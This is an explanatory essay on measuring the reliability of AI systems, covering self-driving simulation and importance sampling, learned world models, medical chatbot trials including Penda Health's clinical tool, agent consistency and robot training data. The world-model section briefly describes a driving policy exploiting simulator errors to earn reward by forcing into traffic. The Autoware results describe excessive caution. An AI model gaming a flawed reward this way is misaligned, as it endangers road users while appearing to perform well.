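The simplest kind of simulation replays a recorded drive with new software in control. If engineers replay everything the fleet recorded, common and rare events appear in their true proportions. But the other road users only repeat their recorded movements. If the new software brakes earlier than the original driver, a following car that kept its speed in the recording may run into it, and the simulator counts a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided. The recording also lacks camera images from the new route. Waymo notes that software that only reconstructs recorded scenes produces visual breakdowns when the new route differs too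 much from the original.

Engineers can avoid these problems by checking only whether the software chooses nearly the same actions as before, but this open-loop test can miss serious faults. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, removed 92% of a small driving network, which then failed all five test tasks in a toy simulator. Retraining restored its performance on all five, but storing the smaller network's numbers less precisely made it fail again on tasks that involved stopping and restarting. They found that a network's actions could stay within their tolerance for matching the original while its driving got worse. Each small error changes the network's next input, so errors can build up during a drive.

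### Scenario tests

In a scenario test, engineers stage one kind of situation, such as a car cutting in, and vary its details. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, compare this to a human driving test. For cut-ins, they varied the distance and the difference in speed between the two cars, using 11,701 recorded cut-ins to find which combinations occur in real traffic. They left out cases that were trivial or that no car could survive, and concentrated their tests on the riskiest of the rest.

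*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports simulation tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, on 14 driving skills. Each skill had 33 to 99 cases, with three runs of each case. The system failed a skill if it had a single collision, and it passed six of the 14. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of tests in which someone crossed away from a crosswalk, and it failed unprotected left turns with collisions in only 2.6% of tests. In most of the skills it passed, it tended to be too cautious, often waiting several seconds after a pedestrian had left its path.

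The researchers chose the cases to cover the range of possible dangers rather than to match how often each one occurs, so these percentages are not failure rates for real driving.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes it possible to test mostly dangerous cases and still estimate how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic. Let P(x) be the probability of a particular drive x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. After n simulated drives, the estimated chance of a crash per drive is

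(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)c(xᵢ), with w(x) = P(x)/q(x)

Here c is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight w reduces each crash's contribution to correct for how much the simulator overrepresented that kind of drive.

Suppose a car meets a dangerous cut-in once every 100,000 drives and crashes in a fifth of those cut-ins. Its true rate of crashes from cut-ins is then two per million drives. A tester runs 100,000 simulated drives, with cut-ins either at their natural frequency or a thousand times as often.

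| | Natural frequency | A thousand times too often |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cut-ins | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected crashes | 0.2 | 200 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001 |
| Estimated crashes per million drives | most likely 0 | about 2 |

With 200 crashes, the 95% margin of error is about 14%. The tester would need 100 million drives at the natural frequency to get the same precision.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the car also crashes in situations the tester did not expect. Drives without a cut-in have a weight of about 1.01, so a single crash in one of them would raise the estimate from 2 per million to about 12 per million. If the tester had simulated only drives with cut-ins, she would have missed that crash. The estimate is valid only if the test can produce every kind of drive in which the car might crash.

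Engineers often decide which cases to test most by using a model that was trained on a different driving system to predict where the car will fail. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) correct the model as results come in and always draw a share ε of the cases from natural traffic. This guarantees that the test can reach every failure the simulator can produce and that no importance weight exceeds 1/ε. But if ε is 10%, failures that the model does not predict turn up only a tenth as often as they would in ordinary simulated traffic.

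### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In real traffic, many vehicles can each act at any moment, so nobody can list all the dangerous combinations by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated cars around the test car by trial and error. These cars mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a known probability. The training rewarded them for making the estimate of the crash rate more precise. Because critical moments are rare (the "curse of rarity"), the researchers trained only on those moments, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of time steps.

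On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed about once in 6 million drives of 400 metres in ordinary traffic, and about once in 310 in the trained traffic. The weighted results from the trained traffic agreed with those from ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues needed 91,000 drives on average to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed in ordinary traffic.

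Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but the saving was much smaller. Reaching the required precision takes about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic but took roughly 290 in the trained traffic, because a few heavily weighted crashes dominated the total. For trips of 25 km the saving was about 940-fold. Without retraining, the same traffic also gave a saving of about a thousandfold for a second driving system.

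The researchers then put a real car running Autoware on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. These tests included a real car's brakes and steering, but not real road users.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that on average they equal the result of testing in ordinary simulated traffic. The estimates hold for real roads only if the simulated traffic matches real traffic. The study focused on vehicle movements and road layout and left weather and other conditions for later work.

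### Crash rates for a whole system

Liu and colleagues used a similar method to estimate Autoware's crash rate on whole trips around a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town. About 3,500 laps took some 936 hours on cloud servers. They estimated one crash every 330 miles or so, roughly a thousand times the rate of human drivers.

The test also revealed a previously unknown fault. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The researchers told Autoware's developers, who fixed it. The developers learned of the fault without real use, and they didn't need to know how often the situation occurs to benefit from fixing it.

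Autoware's crash rate is less certain than the fault. The researchers fed the true positions of other road users into the software, so the rate excludes crashes that Autoware would have caused by failing to detect something. They also checked how realistic the simulated traffic was by comparing the crash rate among its human drivers, 2.93 per million miles, with the rate in Michigan's records, 3.00.

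That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the method Liu and colleagues describe, simulated drivers make mistakes such as overlooking a neighbouring car, and the researchers adjust how often each mistake happens until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics. A harder test would be to correctly predict crashes in a city whose records were not used in the adjustment.

### How a learned world model works

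Engineers program the rules of a conventional simulator by hand. A world model learns them from recordings. During training, it receives the past frames of a recorded drive and the action the car took, such as steering left, and predicts the next frame. The training process compares this prediction with what really happened and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If xₜ is the frame at time t and aₜ the action, the model learns the probability

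P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ)

A driving policy, the part of the software that chooses actions, can then drive inside the model. It receives a predicted frame and chooses an action, the model predicts the next frame, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can test the policy by counting collisions, or train it by rewarding progress, penalising collisions, and adjusting the policy after many imagined drives. Dreamer, a series of algorithms, trains policies this way. It predicts a compressed description of each scene instead of full images, which reduces the computation needed for training. Researchers have tried Dreamer mainly in video games and simulated control tasks, and success there does not show that a policy would be safe on the road.

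World models can also generate more examples of rare events. Developers can train a policy on ordinary recordings, pick out the dangerous moments, generate many variations of each, and train the policy further on those. One real near miss might supply hundreds of practice cases, though all would share the world model's errors.

These errors can grow during a drive because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. A 30-second scene at ten frames per second requires 300 successive predictions. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, and it has built a more efficient version of its model for them. During training, a policy can also earn a high reward by exploiting the model's mistakes. If cars in the model always make room for a merging vehicle, the policy may learn to force its way into traffic.

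### What the driving world models have shown

Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Most simulators of this kind learn only from a company's own drives, so a model with broader training may be better at producing scenes that no Waymo car has encountered. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the road, or have the car take a different route from the recorded one. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

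Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded suburban street, and a truck blocking the road while facing the wrong way. They are demonstrations, and the company reported no figures for how much the model had improved driving on real roads. Two months later, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and was lost. The incident shows that a company can simulate a danger before its cars can handle it. It doesn't prove that simulated practice fails, because Waymo had not said whether it trained its cars on simulated floods like the one it published.

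Unusual scenes may also account for only a small share of self-driving car crashes. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

The British company Wayve has developed a series of world models called GAIA. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that generates driving scenes from structured instructions and can also use information from a separate driving model. To illustrate the model's purpose, the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International cites US statistics that a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles and that a vehicle hits a tree in only 0.064% of crashes. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 840 million miles to record one such collision, whereas GAIA-2 can generate rare crashes on demand. But the frequency in this example comes from real crash records, not from the model.

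Wayve makes a stronger claim for the newer GAIA-3. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says that early studies found simulated tests closely mirrored real driving, and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. Close agreement with real driving is the right thing to look for, but how much it supports an estimated failure rate depends on how many cases Wayve compared and whether they included dangerous ones. Fewer rejected tests would make testing cheaper but not, by themselves, make the cars safer.

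NVIDIA offers world models to other developers. Liu and colleagues suggest using its Cosmos models to simulate the sensor data that their own tests left out. NVIDIA has also released OmniDreams, which runs fast enough for a driving policy to interact with it in real time. A developer who tests with either would still have to show that the tests predict what happens on the road.

### How a simulator's errors enter the estimate

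The main objection to estimating failure rates by simulation is that a simulator can produce an event without providing evidence of how often it happens. In the cut-in example, the tester assumed one dangerous cut-in per 100,000 drives. If there is really one per 20,000, the car crashes ten times per million drives instead of the estimated two. Running more simulated drives would make the tester more confident in that estimate without correcting the assumed cut-in rate.

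Errors in simulating how other road users react can be just as damaging. The probability of a whole drive is the product of the probabilities of all their choices, so a simulator that overstates the probability of each of 20 successive choices by 10% overstates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules of chess are exact.

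Recordings of human drivers may not show how people would react to a driverless car. A pedestrian might step in front of a driverless car more readily than in front of a human driver, because she expects the software to stop. Records from a driverless fleet would help, but the first company to enter a city has none from that city. Liu and colleagues name human behaviour over long periods and realistic sensor data as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

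Some situations may also be missing from the simulator, or be easier there than on the road. Waymo has simulated billions of miles, yet its cars still entered closed freeway lanes in October and November 2026, months after a software repair. This is one company's experience, but it is a reason not to treat even very extensive simulation as proof of safety.

### Correcting a simulator with real data

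The best reply to this objection is that developers can measure a simulator's errors and correct for them. To do this, they can split the failure rate for each kind of situation into two parts:

failure rate = frequency of the situation × chance of failing in it

Engineers can count cut-ins in recordings of real driving to find how often they happen, without waiting for crashes. Records from earlier software or human-driven cars can also help. Measuring a frequency to within 10% takes 384 examples. If cut-ins happen once in 10,000 miles, that means about 3.8 million miles of driving, which Waymo's fleet covers in less than a week.

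To correct the chance of failing, engineers can run the same cases in simulation and on a test track. They take the failure rate from a very large number of simulated cases and add the average difference between the real and simulated results in the paired cases. If a share d of the pairs disagree, with as many errors in one direction as in the other, the number of real cases needed for a margin of error m is about

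n = 1.96² × d/m²

Without simulation, p(1 − p) replaces d, where p is the real failure rate. Suppose a car passes too close to a dummy in 20% of difficult cases, and engineers want to estimate this rate to within two percentage points.

| Method | Real cases needed |
|---|---|
| Track tests alone | 1,537 |
| Simulation that disagrees with the track in 2% of cases | 192 |
| Simulation that disagrees in 10% | 960 |
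| Simulation whose failures are unrelated to real ones (32% disagree) | 3,073 |

A good simulator therefore saves almost nine-tenths of the track tests in this example. With a poor one, the correction adds more uncertainty than it removes. The real cases also have to resemble those the engineers want to estimate. Pairs from a dry track can't correct a simulation of snow, and a major software update may bring the car into situations where the old correction no longer holds.

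Small samples are a particular problem. Liu and colleagues staged ten dangerous encounters between a Tesla running FSD and robotic dummies on a real track, and the car passed them all. Even if the ten had been a random sample of such encounters, a car that fails about a quarter of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all ten.

The correction is much less useful for very rare failures. If neither the real car nor the simulated one crashes in a thousand paired cases, their agreement provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. The hardest errors to exclude are deaths that the simulator fails to predict. To show that such deaths are rarer per mile than deaths caused by human drivers, a company would still have to drive the 275 million real miles required by RAND's failure-free test.

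Engineers can reduce the road miles needed to measure a rare failure by splitting it into more common steps, but only for dangers they already know about. For example, they can measure how often pedestrians step into the road, how often the car notices them late, and how well it brakes, each with far fewer miles than they would need to measure fatal crashes directly.

### What simulation saves at each stage

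The savings are largest when engineers know which situation they want to study.

| Task | What simulation can save | Real exposure still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to handle a known danger | Waiting for many more examples | At least a few real examples to check the simulated ones |
| Checking a repair | Much of the wait for the situation to recur | Enough real encounters to confirm that the repair works |
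| Measuring a fairly common failure | Most of the track tests, if the simulator is accurate | Perhaps a few hundred paired cases, plus road data on frequency |
| Finding unknown dangers | Some of the search, among situations the simulator can produce | Driving in each new operating domain |
| Proving a very low death rate | Little, unless other evidence shows that the simulator misses few fatal crashes | Up to hundreds of millions of miles |

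Simulated examples can save considerable time in learning. In the earlier example, Waymo's fleet needed 50 weeks to collect 20 examples of a rare situation, but would meet the first after two and a half weeks on average. If engineers could generate the other 19 from that one, they would save more than 47 weeks. But if the real examples differ in ways the first did not show, the car may learn to handle only one version of the problem.

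Simulation can help prove safety by strengthening the evidence available before a road test. In the earlier Bayesian example, raising the assessor's initial confidence from 50% to 90% cut the test from 300 million miles to 76 million. Simulation results could justify such an increase only if the simulator had correctly predicted the outcomes of real driving that its developers had not used to build or adjust it.

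## Relying on broad pretraining instead of experience in the domain

A model pretrained on much of the internet has already learned from a large written record of human experience, including medical textbooks, driving manuals and accident reports. It may therefore need only a few examples of a new task, while a system trained from scratch would need millions. In the formula T = Σ (Eᵢ / Uᵢ + Wᵢ), this would reduce E, the exposure each stage needs, without anyone having to permit faster use.

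### The learner driver

The AI Futures Project gives the example of a teenager who drives passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. Twenty hours at 25 mph is 500 miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in little more than a minute. But a sixteen-year-old has also been awake for about 80,000 hours, in which she has learned how objects move, how people behave and why a child may follow a ball into the road. The example therefore supports relying on pretraining only if a model can learn from text, images and video what a person learns in childhood. It may learn less, because pretraining data consists mostly of records of what others did, whereas a child acts and sees what happens. But the data can also include thousands of accident reports, which no child has read, so pretraining may teach a model more than a childhood would.

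Learning a task quickly does not show a low failure rate at it. By the rule of three, a learner driver who goes 500 miles without a crash has shown only that she crashes less often than about once every 170 miles. A medical model that learns a task from three examples and then gets 50 cases right has shown only that its failure rate is below about 6%. Even if pretraining cut the miles needed for learning a thousandfold, the test for deaths would still take 275 million failure-free miles.

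### Common and rare failures

The value of pretraining also depends on which failures it prevents. In the earlier example of the long-tailed car, the most common kind of failure occurs once in 1,000 miles, the second a quarter as often, the third a ninth as often, and so on. If pretraining eliminated the ten most common kinds, the car would start with 94% fewer failures. After a million miles, though, it would be no better than a car without pretraining, because engineers would by then have found and fixed those ten kinds in that car too.

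The benefit is much larger if pretraining eliminates nine in ten kinds of failure, rare and common alike. The failure rate would then be a tenth as high at every mileage. Since a tenfold reduction otherwise takes a hundred times as many miles, the car would need only a hundredth of the driving to reach a given failure rate. Reaching one failure per 100 million miles would take about 80 billion miles instead of nearly 8 trillion.

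Written records may cover rare events better than their frequency would suggest, because people write more about unusual events than ordinary ones. Newspapers report a tornado on a highway but not an uneventful commute. However, a news report rarely explains how hard the driver should have braked. Average test scores mostly reflect common cases, so they are a poor guide to how well pretraining covers rare events.

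### Driving models built on general models

In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a Waymo model meant to apply general knowledge to driving. They started with Google's Gemini, a general model trained on text and images, and trained it further on driving logs. EMMA receives camera images, an instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and writes out the car's future positions as plain text. The researchers chose text so that the model could reuse as much of its pretraining as possible. Before choosing a path, EMMA can also describe the scene, locate the important road users and predict what they will do.

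In open-loop tests, EMMA achieved the best planning results so far on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and competitive results on a Waymo collection. Training on more of Waymo's own driving data improved its planning further, so pretraining had not made that data redundant. The researchers also trained EMMA to recognise roads temporarily blocked by construction or emergencies. Waymo's cars faced a similar problem in 2026, when they entered closed freeway lanes. Those failures are not evidence against EMMA, because Hwang and colleagues described several obstacles to using it on the road: it could not combine camera images with lidar or radar, it needed more computing power than conventional models, and testing it in closed loop required expensive simulation of sensor data.

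NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model built on Cosmos-Reason, which NVIDIA had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to give it physical common sense. About 24,700 of these concerned driving. The developers then added driving data with written explanations linking the scene to the car's actions. On difficult cases, the finished model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that only predicted a path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

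This comparison mainly measures the value of reasoning before acting, since it does not test a pretrained model against one without pretraining. The gains are also small compared with what reliability requires. The long-tailed car would cut its failure rate by 35% just by driving 2.4 times as far.

A cleaner test would pretrain only one of two models, train both on the same driving data, and count the dangerous mistakes each makes in a city neither was trained on. The headline results for EMMA and Alpamayo-R1 do not come from such a test. Waymo still plans to test in Madrid before it carries passengers there, although it may be doing so to show that its cars are safe and get permission as much as to help them learn.

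### When people ask a chatbot about symptoms

Medicine provides better evidence, because researchers there have tested general models with the people meant to use them. For a trial led by the University of Oxford, researchers and doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage. Three models given the scenarios directly (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+) identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*.

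The researchers then asked nearly 1,300 volunteers to work through the scenarios. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that those who used chatbots identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right course of action about 44% of the time. They did no better than people who used other methods, such as an internet search. Users often left out relevant information, misunderstood the advice or ignored it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

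Suppose users succeed only when the model can identify the right answer and the conversation gets it across. If the model can identify the answer 94.9% of the time and users succeed 35% of the time, the conversation works in only about 37% of the cases where the model can identify the answer. Perfect medical knowledge would then raise overall success by less than two percentage points, while better questioning could raise it far more. Textbooks may be poor preparation for questioning patients because they describe a case in full, while a real patient may not know which symptoms matter.

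The volunteers acted out written scenarios, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or take the advice more seriously. Even so, the University of Oxford (2026) compares these systems to new medicines and calls for real-world tests before anyone deploys them.

Models also make mistakes that are not caused by a confused conversation. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed four chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients and judged 5% of Claude's answers and 13% of GPT-4o's to be unsafe. Those rates would be far too high for an unsupervised system.

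### The same model in Kenyan clinics

GPT-4o was more useful at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, where trained clinicians used it as a safety check. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the tool, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. It reviews a clinician's notes during the visit and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the clinician may ignore, and red for a warning that she must read before continuing. The clinician makes every decision. Penda wrote instructions for the model that summarised local guidelines and included a few examples of each colour, but did not retrain it.

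Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) | Reduction in March and April (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5%) |
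| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3%) |

The intervals overlap, so some of the improvement between the two periods may be due to chance. The rest probably came from changes to the tool and to how clinicians used it, since Penda kept the same underlying model.

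Penda had changed the tool's timing before the study. At first the tool reviewed the notes when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then she had often explained her plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda made the tool respond as soon as she finished a part of the notes. During the first month, staff who watched clinicians found that warnings were arriving late because too many requests reached the model at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. They also stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics did not have.

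Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. It also told each clinician how often she left red warnings unresolved, compared with her colleagues. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning. This fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at about 40% among the others, whose warnings the software recorded but did not display.

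In February 2024, Penda had introduced an earlier version that clinicians had to open themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda took about a year to get from that version to the one with the better results. This supports a modest form of the slow-feedback claim, because although the model needed no training on Kenyan cases, Penda needed months of real use to learn how to make it helpful.

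OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. Another team, which included three of the same researchers, then tested almost the same tool in a randomised trial with 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports treatment failures within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). Some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped patients a little or not at all.

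Expert reviewers judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often in the group with the tool. This agrees with the first study's main finding, but fewer errors, as judged by the reviewers, did not clearly lead to better health.

The trial is also too small to show that serious harm is rare. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool, which by the rule of three puts the rate below about one in 1,500 patients. That limit applies only when a clinician makes every decision. Experts who examined 1,000 of the model's red warnings considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. Enrolling that many at the trial's pace would take nearly two and a half years.

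The Oxford and Penda trials were both published in 2026 but tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and regard their results as reflecting one point in time. The Penda trial ended in July 2025, and OpenAI had released several stronger models by the time the journal accepted the paper in June 2026.

### Whether more capable agents are more consistent

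Researchers can also test this with software agents by giving successive models the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where they could, so differences between runs on those models came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. Consistency still improved little as the models became more capable. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. Overall reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks, which have fixed tools and rules, and barely on the general-assistant tasks, many of which involve the open web.

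Part of this result depends on the consistency formula, (2p − 1)², which scores constant failure as highly as constant success.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always completes | 20% | 70% |
| Tasks it completes half the time | 20% | 20% |
| Tasks it never completes | 60% | 10% |
| Average success | 30% | 80% |
| Consistency score | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks completed on all five runs | 21% | 71% |

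The newer model is far more useful to someone who needs the same task done correctly every time, yet its consistency score has not changed. On this reading, broad improvements in capability do make agents more reliable, but the formula does not reflect it. METR's data support this reading, since the lengths of task that models complete 50% and 80% of the time have grown at similar rates. OpenAI's spreadsheet results for GPT-6.2 Astra also suggest that newer models can be consistent on a good share of realistic work.

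Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy. Until models reach it, they argue, two models with the same accuracy can carry very different risks. A company can keep a model away from recognisable tasks that it always fails, but it can't do this when the failures are random.

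A user of the newer model in the table would therefore want to know in advance which tasks are in the 70%. Recent models estimate their average success rate better than older ones did, but on the general-assistant tasks they are not noticeably better at telling which of their answers are wrong, and some of the latest are worse at it. So someone would still have to check every answer, including the ones that are reliably right.

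### Tacit knowledge and learning during use

Penda's experience partly supports the argument that organisations depend on knowledge nobody has written down. No medical textbook explains which tests a particular clinic lacks, or that its clinicians write their notes after the patient has left. But Penda's staff could write down much of what they discovered and put it into the model's instructions. They designed the tool so that another model could replace GPT-4o and follow the same instructions from its first day. Acquiring tacit knowledge may therefore take a period of real use, but not a large amount of training data. Another network of clinics would have to discover its own habits, though perhaps more quickly if Penda shared what it had learned.

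Relying on broad pretraining works less well for skills that people cannot put into words. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices who had written advice from AI still struggled with the manual work.

A system could also learn by itself during use, by keeping notes or retraining on records of past cases. At Penda, people did most of the learning. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that drew a red warning when the tool first checked the visit notes fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. If the system itself kept changing, each change would make its earlier safety record weaker evidence of its current safety, as a software update does.

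Learning from users also requires their reactions to be a reliable guide to the quality of the advice. In the randomised trial, experts judged about 92% of the red warnings they examined to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them, and the experts thought clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 72% of cases. A model that learned from clinicians' reactions might have learned to withhold good warnings.

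A model can also learn misleading patterns from records. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one input to Epic's sepsis tool was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly predicting a diagnosis the doctor had already made. It looked accurate on past records but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals.

### Whether mass consumer use supplies the missing experience

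People have hundreds of millions of conversations a day with general models, but these count as experience only if someone can observe the failures. A chatbot company seldom learns whether a person who asked about chest pain had a heart attack. Even Penda, which telephones patients eight days after a visit, obtained outcomes for only about 39% of them in the first study. The randomised trial kept contact with about 99% of its patients, but that took a dedicated research effort.

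A large number of conversations can make up for a low reporting rate. Suppose a company has 300 million conversations a day, one in 100 is medical, and one medical user in 1,000 later reports what happened. The company would collect 3,000 outcomes a day, or 300,000 in 100 days. If none involved serious harm, that would be enough to show that the rate of serious harm is below one in 100,000.

Bias in who reports back is harder to overcome. If people who came to serious harm were only a tenth as likely to report back as everyone else, the true rate of harm would be about ten times the measured rate, and more conversations would not correct the error. To correct it, the company would have to choose some users at random and find out what happened to nearly all of them, which is much more like running a clinical trial than operating a chatbot.

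Consumer use is more helpful for the problem the Oxford trial exposed. Conversations show how people describe their symptoms and what they leave out, so developers can test which follow-up questions bring out the missing facts, and they don't have to wait to learn how each illness ended. These conversations provide much less of the experience a system would need to treat hospital patients on its own, because a conversation at home rarely includes a physical examination, laboratory results or the consequences of a treatment the system chose.

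## Collecting and pooling data for robots

Language models learn from text, and the internet holds an enormous number of examples of the sentences they have to produce. A robot has to produce movements. To learn them from examples, it needs records that pair its sensor readings at each moment, oₜ, with the command its motors received, aₜ, and hardly anyone publishes such records. A model trained on them learns to predict the next sequence of commands from recent observations and an instruction such as "fold the shirt".

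One robot at Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, has three cameras and two arms, each with six joints and a gripper. It receives a command for each joint and gripper 50 times a second, so a complete record contains 700 motor commands per second, along with the images. A video of a person folding a shirt contains no motor commands and does not show how hard the fingers gripped. Recording motor commands requires a robot, usually a skilled operator, and at least as much time as the task itself.

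### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of remote-operation data reported by then held about one year of robot activity, and many robots and operators working in parallel had taken nearly a year to record it. At that rate, a robot data set as large as the model's would take about 100,000 years to collect.

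The estimate depends on how one converts words into time. A person reading 240 words a minute without sleep would read about 12.6 trillion words in 100,000 years. At twice that speed, it would take 50,000 years. Goldberg also assumes that a robot needs as many years of data as a chatbot, that the data must include robot commands, and that collection doesn't speed up.

Collection has since sped up, at least for data from people. Generalist, another company that builds general robot models, had 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Five months later it had more than 500,000 hours, according to its *GEN-1*. That is about 57 years of data, and the total was growing by about 63 years' worth per year. The last two columns of the table start from those 57 years.

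| Data a general-purpose robot needs | Time at Goldberg's rate (1 year of data per year) | Time at 63 years of data per year | Time if that rate doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 100,000 years | 1,600 years | 10.5 years |
| 10,000 years | 10,000 years | 160 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 15 years | 4 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. A robot model that starts from a pretrained language and image model can already recognise a fridge, so it may need much less data than a chatbot did. But it may need more than a chatbot if handling objects depends on details of force and friction that are hard to learn from images. The gap is therefore better evidence of a data shortage in 2025 than of how long it will last. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually and disputes only how soon.

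### What each source of data lacks

In remote operation, a person controls every movement of a robot while a computer records the commands and camera images. This produces the paired images and commands a model needs, but every hour of data requires a robot and a skilled operator. Generalist adds that operators work slowly and less fluidly because they cannot feel what the robot touches and the controls lag.

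Simulation is cheap and works well for robots that fly or walk. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one control policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it worked on real robots without further training. Manipulation (handling objects) is much harder to simulate because the result depends on where a gripper touches an object, how both deform, and how tiny variations in their surfaces change the friction. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Robots that handle objects well in simulation therefore often fail with real ones.

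Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would fill a third of the gap if all of it were usable. But much of it doesn't show people handling objects, and software can only roughly reconstruct three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Generalist avoids these problems by paying for new recordings. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes how people wear pincers that capture small hand movements along with images. The pincers cost far less than a robot and record work at human speed. They do not record how a particular robot's motors behave, so the model still has to practise on the robot.

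A robot's own attempts provide data from the same body the model controls, including the mistakes that model makes. However, the robot has to be good enough for someone to let it try, and a person usually has to judge the result and put everything back in place. Thousands of industrial robots work around the clock, but Goldberg says companies save little of their data. Most of these robots repeat the same weld or paint stroke, so their data would add little variety.

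### Training one model for different bodies

Pooling helps only if a model can learn from robots other than the one it will control. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), the starting point for much of this work, combined more than a million recorded attempts from 22 kinds of robot and involved 21 institutions. Google DeepMind, one of them, reported that when labs had little data, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods those labs had developed for their own robots. A larger model was about three times as successful as its predecessor at skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings.

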